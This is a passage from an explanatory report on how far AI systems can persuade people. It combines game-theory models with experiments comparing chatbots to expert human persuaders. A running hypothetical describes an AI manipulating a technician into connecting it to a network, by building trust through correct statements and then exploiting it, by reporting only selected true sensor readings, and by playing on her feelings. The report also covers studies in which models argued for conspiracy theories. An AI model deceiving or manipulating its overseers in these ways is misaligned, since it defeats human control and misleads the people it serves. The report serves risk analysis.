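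A sender who knows the audience better can come closer to the bound. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) changes the example so that the judge knows how often defendants are guilty but the inexperienced prosecutor does not. If he correctly guessed 30%, he would win 60% of the time. If he guessed 40%, he would plan an investigation that points to guilt for two-thirds of the innocent. The judge would work out that only 39% of the defendants with evidence against them are guilty and acquit them all, so he would win nothing by being slightly too ambitious. If he guessed 20%, he would be too cautious and win 47.5% of the time. An AI that models its listener well could therefore have a large advantage over a clumsy human, although neither can exceed the bound.

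### When talk costs nothing

The judge can rely on the prosecutor's reports because the law requires the prosecutor to disclose everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention other settings that come close to this, such as clinical trials that researchers must register before they enrol anyone. No similar rule binds an AI in a chat window, which can type anything. Economists call such communication cheap talk, because the sender loses nothing by sending a message, whether it is true or false.

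Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows a number the receiver needs, and whose interests only partly match the receiver's. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only which range the number falls in. The receiver can learn more when their interests are closer.

Suppose, for example, that an AI needs the network for a maintenance job that is equally likely to take any length of time from zero to ten hours. The technician wants to allow exactly the time the job needs, and the AI wants one hour more. Each considers an hour too many as bad as an hour too few. If the technician believed exact figures, the AI would always add an hour, so exact figures are useless to her.

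The technician can still believe a vaguer report. Suppose the AI says only whether the job needs more or less than three hours. She then allows the middle of the range, which is 6.5 hours for "more" and 1.5 hours for "less". For a job of exactly three hours, the AI would like her to allow four, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport longer or shorter jobs. Reports with more than two ranges would not work here. If the AI wanted 2.5 extra hours or more, she could learn nothing from it.

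An AI that wants the cable plugged in every night, whatever the state of the cooling, shares no interests with her on this question. If some message could get her to plug it in, the AI would send that message every night, so the message would carry no information about the cooling and she would have no reason to act on it. Her belief stays at 1% and she never connects the cable. The limit on how often the AI can persuade her therefore falls from 2% to zero, which is the strongest guarantee distrust can give. This guarantee covers only bare assertions, since a thermometer she can read herself is evidence even if the AI points it out. The drawback is that she also ignores the AI on the one night in a hundred when it is right.

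Habu, in a thesis on trust in communication, treats Bayesian persuasion and cheap talk as opposite ends of a scale. The audience can trust the sender to follow a known communication strategy in Bayesian persuasion, but not in cheap talk. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2020) study the cases in between. They point out that a credible institution must be able to deliver bad news as well as good. In an example from the published version, *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank issues its official report with some probability and otherwise releases whatever message the country's leader prefers. A firm deciding how much to invest can't tell which kind of report it has received.

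### How much trust does an unlikely claim need?

The technician is in much the same position as that firm. Let t be the probability she gives to the sender being honest, here meaning that it knows the truth and reports it. Otherwise, she assumes it would claim that the cooling has failed whether or not it had. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, analyses this kind of adviser, who is either good and truthful or bad and always pushing for the same decision.

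If the cooling really has failed, both kinds of sender say so, and the chance of hearing the claim is 1. If it hasn't, only a dishonest sender makes the claim, and the chance is 1 − t. The claim is therefore 1 / (1 − t) times as likely when it is true as when it is false. By Bayes' rule,

posterior odds = prior odds / (1 − t).

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Even a sender that the listener thinks is as likely to be honest as not (t = 0.5) can only double those odds to 2 to 99, which raises her probability from 1% to about 2%.

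| Trust that the sender is honest (t) | Belief in a claim that started at 1% | Belief in a claim that started at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 9% |

For the listener to think a claim 50% likely, her doubt about the sender must be about as small as the probability she first gave the claim. This gives the screening premise some support, because strange claims need far more trust than ordinary ones. But most of the effect comes at the very top of the trust scale. If she first thought a claim 1% likely, raising her trust from 0.5 to 0.9 adds seven percentage points to her belief, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about forty.

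Morris also allows for an adviser who is honest but sometimes wrong. If the technician thinks an honest sender is right nine times in ten, its message can multiply the odds of the claim by only nine, even if she fully trusts its honesty, and her belief in the claim can't rise above about 8%. Doubts about competence therefore protect her in the same way as doubts about motives. She would lose most of that protection if she knew the AI was far more capable than any human, so this is one case where greater intelligence does raise the limit on her belief.

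### Ten correct statements

So far her trust has been fixed. Now suppose that before mentioning the cooling, the AI makes ten statements she can check, and all are correct. She thinks an honest sender would always get them right, while a dishonest one would get each right only half the time. Each correct statement therefore doubles the odds that the sender is honest. The odds start at 1 to 1 and reach 1,024 to 1 after ten statements, so her trust rises from 0.5 to about 0.999.

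The AI then makes the same claim about the cooling. Its odds rise from 1:99 to about 1,025:99, and her belief reaches 91%. Seven correct statements would have been enough to take her belief past 50%.

This is consistent with the bound, which allowed her to act on at most 2% of nights, because the bound describes what she expects. Before the conversation, she thinks there is a 0.5% chance that the sender is honest and the cooling has failed, and about a 0.05% chance that the sender is dishonest, gets all ten statements right by luck and then makes the claim anyway. She therefore expects to plug in the cable with a probability of about 0.55%. But the bound protects her only if she is right about how dishonest senders behave. If the real sender is dishonest and careful, it gets the ten statements right every time, and she plugs in the cable every time.

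The result is very different if the receiver expects dishonest senders to behave well at first. If she thinks a dishonest sender would also get all ten statements right, the record is equally likely from either kind of sender, so her trust stays at 0.5 and the probability she gives the claim stays at 2%. If she thinks a dishonest sender would get each statement right 90% of the time, ten correct statements raise that probability to just under 4%, and it takes 44 to raise it above 50%.

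So the protection depends on one assumption about the sender, which the technician can't easily test. The best evidence comes from occasions when a dishonest sender would have gained by lying. An AI that wants control of the network loses nothing by warning correctly about a failing disk, so even many such warnings should count for very little. People who trust an assistant because it has been right about hundreds of small things are probably giving that record too much weight.

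A sender can also gain trust by speaking against its apparent interest. In the simple model, a dishonest AI always claims that the cooling has failed, so a single message that the cooling is fine would prove the AI honest. A real manipulator would quickly notice this and could send that message to gain trust. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a milder version, in which a car salesman tells some buyers that a car is not for them. The credibility he gains makes other buyers willing to pay more.

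### Credibility built up and then spent

If careful receivers expected every dishonest sender to behave well early on, they would ignore early good behaviour. Dishonest senders would then have no reason to behave well and would lie at once, which would make a good record informative again. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) gave the standard model of how one party decides whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, when only behaviour can show reliability. Someone becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, so even an enemy has reason to act like a friend for a while. The model also identifies when it is advantageous to exploit that reputation. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), the usual pattern in this literature is a period of building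 trust followed by exploitation, which destroys the trust.

A sender in this position weighs what a lie would gain today against what its credibility would bring later. Where two parties will need each other for years, this can keep even a selfish adviser honest, and Sobel offers his theory as one reason long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. Reputation restrains a sender best when no single favour is worth more to it than the whole future relationship. It protects the technician much less, because once the cable is in, the AI may never need her trust again, so the threat of losing it would not deter the AI.

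In the simplest case, one false statement exposes the liar, because honest senders never make any, but real advisers make honest mistakes. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to insiders and market gurus whose private information is itself unreliable. The public can't tell a lie from an error, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Suppose an honest sender is right 90% of the time and a dishonest one 50%. Ten correct statements raise a listener's belief that the sender is honest from 50% to 99.7%, and one false statement then lowers it only to 98.6%.

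People do manage their credibility in this way. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) ran an experiment in which a leader knew more than the followers about the returns on a joint investment, and often stood to gain more from it. Leaders kept their followers' confidence by passing up some chances to recommend investing, even when doing so might have been profitable. If ordinary people work this out, we should expect a capable AI to do so too.

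Distrust also changes what honest senders say. In Morris's model, a good adviser worries that an unwelcome recommendation, even a true one, will make her look biased and weaken her advice on later questions. If she cares enough about those questions, she distorts her advice, the decision maker learns to ignore it, and no information gets through. An honest AI might likewise keep quiet about a real cooling failure because asking for the cable would make it look dishonest. A company that tells its staff to doubt everything the AI says may therefore lose the useful advice it wanted.

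### Easy to accept, hard to find

In the prosecutor's example, anyone can find the best message with a little algebra. Choosing what to say is usually much harder, and a result from computer science helps explain why. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) considers a sender who has a set of true facts and may report any selection of them. The sender must work out whether some selection would raise the receiver's belief in a claim to a given threshold.

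He proves that this problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed answer can be checked quickly, but computer scientists believe that no method can always find one quickly. The problem is hard because one fact can change what another means. A stopped fan is alarming when the temperature is rising, but harmless if you know that an engineer has just switched on its replacement. A sender therefore can't score each fact separately and report the best ones. With 50 facts, there are about a thousand trillion possible selections.

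The proof turns the exact cover puzzle into a persuasion problem. In this puzzle, you have a list of sets and must choose some that together contain every item exactly once. Wojtowicz builds one fact from each set so that a selection of facts makes the claim certain only if the matching sets solve the puzzle. A fast general method for persuasion would therefore also solve exact cover quickly, along with every other problem in a large class for which researchers have sought fast general methods for decades without success.

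The receiver has a much easier job, because she only has to judge how likely the facts she is given make the claim. Wojtowicz suggests that people accept stories from others, even when all the information is public, because recognising a good explanation takes far less work than finding one. This difference also means that intelligence helps a sender within the limit, since a more capable sender can search more selections of facts and find persuasive ones that a human advocate would miss.

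It is hard to say how large that advantage would be. The theorem concerns the worst case, in which the work of finding the best selection can grow exponentially with the number of facts, so even a superintelligence might fail to find it. Other cases are easy for anyone. If each fact is one noisy measurement and the claim is about their average, the sender can pick the highest readings. Extra intelligence should help most with problems between these extremes, and nobody has measured how many real attempts at persuasion are of that kind.

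### Where the guarantees fail

An ideal Bayesian never does worse on average by listening. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore note that if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, those people may not be fully rational. They see a possible sign of this in lobbying. In their example, a lobby facing a rational politician should commission either a fully revealing study or no study, but real industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. One possible explanation is that the intended audience isn't fully rational, though Kamenica and Gentzkow allow for others, such as lobbies that can distort results afterwards or interests that differ from those in the example.

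Such harm occurs most clearly when the AI reports only selected facts. Suppose the server room has 40 sensors. Each has a 40% chance of reading high if the cooling has failed and a 20% chance if it hasn't, so one high reading doubles the odds of a failure. On an ordinary night, when the cooling is working, about eight sensors will read high. The AI reports those eight readings truthfully and leaves out the rest. A technician who ignores how the readings were selected doubles her odds eight times and becomes 72% sure that the cooling has failed. All 40 readings together would have put the probability at about 0.03%.

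A better reasoner would ask how the AI chose those eight. If she knows that there are 40 sensors and that the AI would have reported every high reading, she can infer that the other 32 were low. Kamenica (2019), in a review of the field, says that it assumes decision makers who understand how their information was produced. The technician may not know how many sensors there are, and in most real cases nobody could list all the facts that a sender left out. Eilat and Neeman (2023) note that deception need not involve lying, so requiring an AI to say only true things would not prevent this kind of deception. They also observe that a receiver who doesn't believe the sender cannot be deceived, but the technician can confirm that each of these readings is true.

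Simple counting errors can do as much damage. Suppose the cooling alarm reaches the technician through ten monitoring programs that all copy the same feed. One alarm from that feed should double her odds, raising her probability from 1% to about 2%. If she treats the ten as independent, she doubles her odds ten times and arrives at 91%, the same figure that ten correct statements produced earlier. Sperber and colleagues worried about this mistake when a claim spreads through a crowd.

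The bound also assumes a fixed threshold. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender can't affect the receiver's payoffs, so their results cover only changes in belief. But persuasion ordinarily includes changing what people want. An AI that makes the technician feel sorry for it, or resentful towards her employer, may leave her belief about the cooling at 1% and still lower the probability at which she is willing to act. The model puts no limit on how far that probability could fall.

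The receiver also needs a prior probability for everything that might be true. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant expected that defining the set of possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. The technician has some idea of how often cooling systems fail, but she has probably never considered whether a backup controller might need the network to release a fire door. When the AI describes that possibility, she has to make up a probability on the spot, with the AI's description already in mind.

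## Do AI systems already out-persuade people, and why?

An ideal listener's distrust can limit how much any sender persuades them, but nobody listens that carefully, so only experiments can show how much people change their minds in practice. Since 2024, researchers have had AI systems argue with many thousands of people in text chats. Some have put skilled humans in the same chats, which directly tests whether the best human persuaders are already close to the limit set by the audience. Much of this work comes from a group around Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

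### Champions and canvassers against a chatbot

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison. The researchers ran four experiments, in which AI systems and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, publicly fixing their main analyses before collecting any data.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The ten policies included keeping the monarchy, allowing more immigrants and returning historic objects to their countries of origin. Participants were randomly assigned an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. They chatted with the persuader by text, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Effects are given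 in percentage points (pp), meaning the average shift on the 0–100 scale compared with the control group. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to rely on information.

The researchers tried hard to find humans who could win. They used 132 ordinary online workers as a baseline. They had also run a four-round tournament among 1,154 such workers and invited roughly the top tenth, of whom 87 took part. Another 56 persuaders were elite debaters. Each had made the semifinals or better at a leading international contest, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies and spent about eight paid hours on research. The researchers also recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the baseline group competed for prizes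 of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI | 12.9 | |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, where the AI did slightly better than it did overall. The AI was ahead on all ten policies. Its lead was largest among people who initially disagreed with the policy, perhaps because people who already agree have less room to move further in favor.

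These effects are large for political persuasion. The campaign advertisements that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested moved opinions of candidates by about 1.2 points on the same scale, so even an ordinary worker moved opinions about four times as far. A conversation lasts much longer than an advertisement, and most people have firmer views on presidential candidates than on museum collections. Still, in a 2025 *Nature* paper, Hause Lin and colleagues found that conversations with AI could also shift people's preferences between the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal, notes that this was a controlled experiment, so the shift can't simply reflect which voters chose to talk to a chatbot.

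### Words per minute

The second experiment tested why AI did better. In the first, debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while AI replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. AI therefore had far higher throughput, meaning content delivered per unit of time.

Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders match the length and pace of human replies. These versions aimed for about 51 words a reply and paused for about 92 seconds before sending it. Their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

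The researchers think slowing the AI down mainly reduced how much information it gave. The slower AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, while the unrestricted AI made about 37. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they learned from it both fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell only about half as much, and they found it more human. Across all the groups of human persuaders and versions of AI, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. For a given number of claims, there was no clear difference between human and AI persuaders.

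The idea came from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025). It found that telling a model to supply information was the most effective instruction for changing opinions, and that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect. *Scientific American*, reporting on this paper and Lin's, noted that bots could shift political attitudes even when their claims were wrong.

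The experiment with the slowed-down AI shows convincingly that throughput matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the restriction also changed the length of the replies and the delay. The debaters' figures are also hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about three to about four and a half. The slowed-down AI made 12 claims in slightly shorter messages and did no better than the debaters, though it should have beaten them comfortably if only the number of claims mattered. Perhaps good debaters persuade more with each claim, or perhaps the amount of relevant text has an effect of its own.

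### Had the humans reached the limit?

If the audience limit for a 14-minute chat about these policies were only just above what a good persuader achieves, anyone with some skill would get close to it and extra talent would add little. The human results look much like this. World-class debaters beat random online workers by less than four points, and most individuals in each group came within about a point of their group's average. The highest of 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

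Coaching added little as well. For eight hours, 43 of the debaters used a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. The tool also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could easily be chance.

AI moved people by about 13 points, while human persuaders moved the same kind of people, on the same policies and through the same chat window, by about ten, so the humans had not reached the audience's limit. Their results were probably similar to each other because they were all limited by how fast a person can think and type. That similarity is therefore weaker evidence of a limit in the audience than it would have seemed without the AI results.

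The slowed-down AI is better evidence for the sceptics. It could draw on far more knowledge than any debater, yet at human speed it only matched them. The best humans may already be close to the limit of how far this audience can be persuaded in a fixed number of words. On this reading, the full-speed AI won by sending a larger amount of acceptable material, and it was no better than a good debater at choosing what to put in 50 words. Under the search premise, intelligence helps mainly by improving that choice, but this experiment showed no sign of such an advantage.

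That could still change. Nobody had trained these models to persuade in short messages, and an instruction to supply information probably suits long replies better than short ones. The chat also held the humans back a little more than typing usually would. The researchers had disabled pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and the humans couldn't start writing until the other person had replied.

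### Do bigger models persuade better?

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) found that making a language model larger soon stopped making its single written messages more persuasive. In the study, 24 models wrote 720 messages on ten US political issues. The models ranged from about 70 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to commercial systems with hundreds of billions or more. Nearly 26,000 Americans took part, and those outside the control group read one message of about 200 words, written by either a model or a human researcher.

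A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. On the fitted curve, making a model ten times larger added about 2.9 points, whether it started at one billion parameters or ten billion. In direct comparisons, the largest models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not clearly more persuasive than one with seven billion parameters. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

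The larger models seemed to be more persuasive because they were better at the basics of writing a coherent message that stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. When Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message on these basics and took the score into account, model size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The largest models already had full marks, so the researchers expected further growth to add little to the persuasiveness of single messages and wrote of an "imminent ceiling".

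This is some of the best evidence for a nearby limit, because the effect levelled off while the models kept growing. But this happened with one format and one kind of training, and the same study notes that models trained specifically to persuade might do better. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites a later result of this kind, in which particular post-training methods made a small open model at least as persuasive as a much larger one. Post-training is the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text.

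Switching from a single message to a conversation may matter even more. In 2024, humans and machines were about equally persuasive in 200-word messages, but by 2026 machines were well ahead in chats where they could write 2,000 words. So even if single messages plateau in persuasiveness, conversations may not.

Conversation doesn't always help. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which AI persuaded people to moderate their political views, but tailored messages and long exchanges worked no better than one basic argument. This goes against the idea that AI gains a great deal by tailoring its message to each listener. It is compatible with the throughput result if the long exchanges contained little extra information, but it suggests that talking back and forth does not in itself make AI more persuasive.

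### True claims and false ones

If people could reliably spot bad arguments, a persuader would do better when arguing for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI that was allowed to lie then argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

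The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had lost almost all its safeguards through further training. Participants' average belief in the theory started at about 55 out of 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it, a difference in size that could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o complied just as readily and had similar effects. One participant, who wondered whether the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, went from 49% confidence to 99%.

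People also rated the AI that argued for the conspiracy as making stronger arguments and giving more new information than the one that argued against it. This is a problem for the screening premise. The theories were odd, but participants already gave them some credence, and fluent text with apparent evidence gave them little reason to start doubting. Costello and colleagues think people can't check facts in the middle of a conversation.

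The truth did have some advantages. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of participants changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for one. A second AI conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief to about six points below its starting level. But the researchers gave this correction immediately and told participants that the first AI had misled them, and few victims of a real manipulator would find that out so soon.

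The last experiment, which used newer models, also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the proportion who would post in support of it fell by about 24 percentage points. Arguing for the theory raised that proportion by at most nine points, which could have been chance. People seem to become more careful when others will see what they believe. A sender would avoid this added caution if it needed someone to act alone, like our technician on her night shift.

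Telling the model to use only accurate claims reduced the effect of its arguments for a conspiracy theory from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its arguments against one remained about as effective as before. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model started gathering accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. The model could still mislead by choosing which true facts to present, like the AI that reported only the eight high sensor readings, and here the method worked on real people.

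Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points in the last experiment, noticeably more than GPT-4o had. That might mean that persuasive power grows as models improve, but the comparison is weak because the researchers recruited these participants separately and had changed the procedure. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite being instructed to argue for it, which lowered belief by 14 points. A developer's choices about what a model will argue for can therefore currently affect people's beliefs more than the model's capability does.

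The experiments also show that some listeners are much easier to persuade than others. The researchers used a machine-learning method to predict who would move furthest, then compared the effect of arguing for a theory with that of arguing against it. The gap between the two outcomes was 39 points for the most persuadable quarter of participants and 17.5 points for the least persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, as the trust premise predicts, while frequent users of AI were harder to move. Political views, age and religiosity had no reliable effect. An average of 13 points can therefore include a group that moves much further, and a sender with enough data could look for that group.

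Deception also succeeded when the listeners had money at stake. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to a quiz with two options per question. Either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned a bonus for persuading them argued for one of the options, which might be right or wrong. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time. When that answer was wrong, Claude succeeded 46% of the time and humans 35%. Claude's messages expressed more conviction than the humans' did. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's influence declined over the ten questions as people discovered that it was unreliable.

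### From opinions to actions

The technician may agree with the AI and still leave the cable alone, so it matters whether AI can also change what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as voting reform, nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails. A conversation with AI, usually about seven minutes long, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

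The researchers found no sign that the versions of AI that changed opinions most also got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Both experiments had too few cases to rule out a moderate correlation. The first result, for example, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

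Instructing the model to provide facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Other strategies included asking people to plan exactly when and how they would sign, and leading them through a series of growing commitments. Letting the model combine all the methods worked best, raising signing by 23.7 points. The strategies differed far less in their effect on signing than on opinions, so having the conversation at all seems to have mattered more than the technique.

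Changes of opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the petition, while additional signatures came mostly from people who already did. Campaigners call changing opinions persuasion and gaining signatures from supporters mobilisation, but this report counts both as persuasion. In the Bayesian model, mobilisation is closer to lowering the threshold for acting than to raising belief in a claim. An AI trying to get a cable plugged in might therefore do better by approaching an employee who already thinks the rule against it is silly than by giving dozens of facts to one who firmly opposes plugging it in.

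The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £820,000 for that charity over seven years. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. In the June 2026 version of the paper, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 17.2p, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.4p.

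AI's advantage therefore extends beyond stated opinions to actions, at least small ones. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the canvassers, because they had to type and many of their skills depend on meeting people in person.

### Months later

The effects of both AI and human persuaders on people's opinions faded substantially over the following months. Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their participants to a follow-up survey in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversation in the first two experiments and five months after it in the third. In the donation experiment, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

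This doesn't fit the fear that one chat with a machine could permanently change what someone believes, though some effects do seem to last longer. In an earlier experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Science*, 2024), conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The difference may be that a conspiracy theory rests on specific evidence that an AI can refute, while news and friends keep restoring people's earlier opinions on immigration.

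How reassuring the fading is depends on what the sender wants. A campaign that talks to voters in January may have gained little by November, but one that talks to them the day before they vote may need the effect to last only until the next day. The technician has to be persuaded only once, and changing her mind a week later wouldn't undo what had already happened. When contact is repeated, it matters most whether new conversations add to the effect of earlier ones or only restore what has faded, and these experiments were not designed to test that.

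### What would ten more points take?

If AI persuades by supplying more information, a future system might supply far more. The relation between claims and effect allows a rough estimate of how much more persuasive that could make it. The following calculation is illustrative, because it extends the relation well beyond anything researchers have tested.

In the second experiment, the slowed-down AI made 12 claims per conversation and the ordinary AI made 37, and their effects differed by 4.2 points. If the effect grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, every doubling adds the same amount. Going from 12 to 37 takes about 1.62 doublings, so each doubling adds 4.2 / 1.62 ≈ 2.59 points. Adding ten more points would then require

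37 × 2^(10 / 2.59) ≈ 540 claims.

The AI made its 37 claims in about 1,900 words (roughly 6.5 replies at 294 words a reply). At the same density, 540 claims would fill about 28,000 words, which would take nearly two hours to read at 240 words a minute.

| Additional effect (pp) | Claims needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 8 minutes |
| 5 | 140 | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 540 | nearly 2 hours |
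| 15 | 2,060 | over 7 hours |

On these figures, an AI that filled almost all of the technician's eight-hour shift with text would gain about 15 points over one that talked to her for 15 minutes. This may well be an overestimate, since people get tired and bored, and later claims will often repeat earlier ones. The estimate also depends heavily on the slope. If we draw the line from the coached debaters, who made about four and a half claims, to the ordinary AI, ten more points would require around 6,000 claims, which would take most of 24 hours to read.

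This supports the sceptics on one point, which is that writing speed is a poor reason to expect persuasion to keep growing with intelligence. AI's main advantage so far is that it writes faster than people can, and people's reading speed will soon limit that advantage. Its replies already appear at once, so making it faster would achieve almost nothing.

This limit applies only to adding more claims of the same quality, so it is not a general limit on persuasion. A more intelligent sender might choose better claims and need fewer of them. It could also change the audience or the subject. The newer models in the conspiracy experiments raised belief by up to 23 points in an ordinary chat, because their listeners started out undecided. The formula also doesn't apply to actions. The petition experiments found no link between how much people said they had learned and how many of them signed.

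### Outside the paid chat

None of these participants had much to lose. Changing your mind about the monarchy in a survey has no consequences, adding a signature means getting a few emails, and the donations came out of a £1 bonus. A person who could lose her job for a mistake needs stronger reasons to act and has more reason to stop and think, so the same conversation should have less effect on her.

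The human persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI may not out-persuade people whom the audience already knows and trusts, and nobody has tested a frontier model against a relative or long-standing colleague. The voting experiments suggest that this gap is serious, since a standard reminder worked far better when a friend sent it.

Speech would also narrow the gap in word count. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a debater who could talk for 95 seconds would produce about 240 words instead of 54. That is close to the length of an AI's written reply, and a speaking AI could go only a little faster before it became hard to follow. If throughput explains AI's lead, most of it should vanish on the telephone. Voice and face might help either side, although the studies that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found only a small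 advantage for video over text.

Finally, every participant had agreed to a conversation and received about £12 an hour. A canvasser first has to get someone to open the door, and a campaign's messages compete with everything else on a person's phone. The experiments measure what happens once someone is reading and replying, so they provide very little evidence about how many people would spend 14 minutes talking to a machine that contacted them uninvited.

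## How much depends on reaching people and on who seems to be speaking?

Outside a paid experiment, several steps have to succeed before a persuader can change what someone does. The message has to reach a person, and she has to pay attention to it, accept the sender as someone worth listening to, and be persuaded by the content. The effect then has to last until she gets a chance to act. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) use a shorter, two-step version, in which a person receives a message and then accepts it. They point out that almost all research on AI persuasion measures only the second step.

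### From a million voters to two hundred

Suppose a campaign wants to use a chatbot to win votes in a referendum five weeks away, in a region with a million voters. It buys online advertisements that invite people to chat. The votes it gains are the number of voters multiplied by the success rate at each step:

votes gained = voters × reach × attention × source × persuasion × lasting

| Step | Rate | People left |
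|---|---|---|
| Reach: the advertisement appears on their screen | 60% | 600,000 |
| Attention: they reply to the chatbot at least twice | 0.9% | 5,400 |
| Source: they don't leave because they distrust the chatbot | 80% | 4,320 |
| Persuasion: the chat wins them over | 13% | about 560 |
| Lasting: they still agree five weeks later | 38% | about 210 |

The rates for reach and source are invented for this example. The other three rates come from tests by Chen and colleagues, in which a chatbot raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later. Even with effects of that size, the campaign changes the votes of only 0.02% of the population.

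By the same calculation, a perfect persuader, which permanently won over everyone it talked to, would gain the campaign 4,320 votes instead of 210. The campaign would gain about as much by keeping its ordinary chatbot and getting 18% of the people who saw the advertisement to talk to it, instead of 0.9%. Better arguments can't raise that percentage, because people hear them only after they start talking to the chatbot.

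### What it costs to start a conversation

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) accepts the experimental evidence that AI persuades well, but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part of political persuasion. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects obstacles like these to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether the aim is to spread a conspiracy theory or to talk people out of one.

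The best measurements of the attention step come from two small advertising campaigns that Chen and colleagues ran on Meta's platforms. In the first, they spent about $200 on advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people wrote at least one statement to it. In the second, they offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw that advertisement, 102 wrote at least one statement and 73 wrote at least two.

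The 99% figure shows how few conversations a single advertisement produces, even with a small payment. It doesn't show that 99% of people refuse to discuss politics with an AI, because people scroll past most advertisements and many of the 8,253 may hardly have noticed this one. The payment did help, since the campaign that offered it got about four times as many conversations per advertising dollar.

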